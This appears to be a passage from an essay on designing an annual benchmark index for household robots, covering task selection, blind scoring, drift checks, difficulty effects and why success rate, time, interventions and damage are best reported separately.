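A workable version could start from those 240 trials. The 30 household tasks would each take a person between five seconds and five minutes, with some short and fiddly and others long and easy. The organisers would choose one standard wheeled robot with two arms and buy several of them, along with spare parts and duplicates of every object. Each system would try each task eight times, in rooms it had not seen and with no training on the test tasks. The scorer would not know which system was running.

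Before the first test, ten people would do each task by hand to establish the human times. A few more would do the tasks by controlling the robot remotely, as in Chen and colleagues' test, and the organisers would drop any task the robot's body couldn't manage.

Every year, the organisers would test three new systems and retest two old ones to check whether the test itself had changed. If a system from 2026 scored 15 points higher in 2028 with the same software, the evaluators had probably become more lenient or the rooms easier. A change of less than about nine points could be luck, so a slow drift in the test would take several years to detect.

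Testing five systems would take five working weeks a year, or ten weeks of staff time with one person running the trials and another scoring them. A university laboratory could manage that. The limit of five minutes per task keeps the total low. If the organisers added one half-hour chore and the robot worked at a fifth of human speed, eight trials would take 20 hours, half as long as all the other trials together. Measuring a time horizon would require many tasks of that length once robots became good at the short ones.

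Several of these choices would change the trend as well as the starting level, and difficulty has the largest effect. In the formula that Nguyen and colleagues use, raising a system's ability θ by 1 takes its success rate from 50% to 73% on tasks of medium difficulty. The same improvement takes it from 5% to about 13% on hard tasks and from 95% to 98% on easy ones. So an index of hard tasks would rise slowly for years and then quickly, even if the robots improved steadily.

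Testing every system on a standard robot would keep hardware from affecting the trend, but the index would then miss progress that comes from better hands. Letting companies bring their own robots would capture that progress, but it would then be unclear whether an improvement came from the hand or the model. A time limit of ten times as long as a human takes would make a slow system's score jump suddenly once it became fast enough to finish within the limit.

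Replacing tasks can even reverse the trend. If the organisers swapped ten tasks that every robot could do for ten that none could, the average would fall by 33 points with no change in the robots. They should therefore calculate each year's change only from tasks that were in both years' tests.

Chen and colleagues use public layouts for their main scores and check each system on hidden ones to discourage teams from tuning their systems to particular layouts. An index could do the same with rooms and objects. A large gap between the public and hidden scores would suggest that a team had tuned its system to the public set.

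### Separate measures

Even a well-designed average combines things that don't improve together. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on eight simulated two-armed tasks, recording success, time, smoothness, collisions, dropped objects and other measures. The model with the highest success rate on a task also came first in 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. It would come first in about a fifth of them by chance, so a high success rate goes with better performance on the other measures, but only weakly.

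In their box-packing task, for example, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of attempts, and ACT, a simpler model trained for that one task, succeeded in 48%. An index of success rates would put π0.5 slightly ahead. But ACT's movements were about four times smoother, and its arms travelled well under half as far, so someone sharing a kitchen with the robot might prefer ACT.

A success rate also treats all failures alike. Nguyen and colleagues stopped two of their tests for safety, one after a single trial and the other after nine, and scored the remaining trials as zero. A robot that might wreck a microwave therefore got the same 0% as one that harmlessly missed the handle.

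It would be better to publish four numbers from the same trials: the success rate on unfamiliar tasks, the time taken compared with a person, the number of interventions, and the number of trials in which the robot damaged something or had to be stopped. A fifth, the success rate after 100 demonstrations per task, would require a separate round of tests. In Nguyen and colleagues' rankings, the model that did best without task training was often not the best with it, which suggests that the extra round would be worth running.

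People usually argue for a single number because it is easy to remember, and METR's time horizon shows how well that can work. But anyone who combines these measures has to decide how many extra successes make up for one broken plate, and a different answer could put a different robot first. Readers also need different parts of the result. A hotel that folds the same towels all year can easily record 100 demonstrations, so it would look at the success rate after training. A family would care more about how the robot does with a pan it has never seen, and how often someone has to help.
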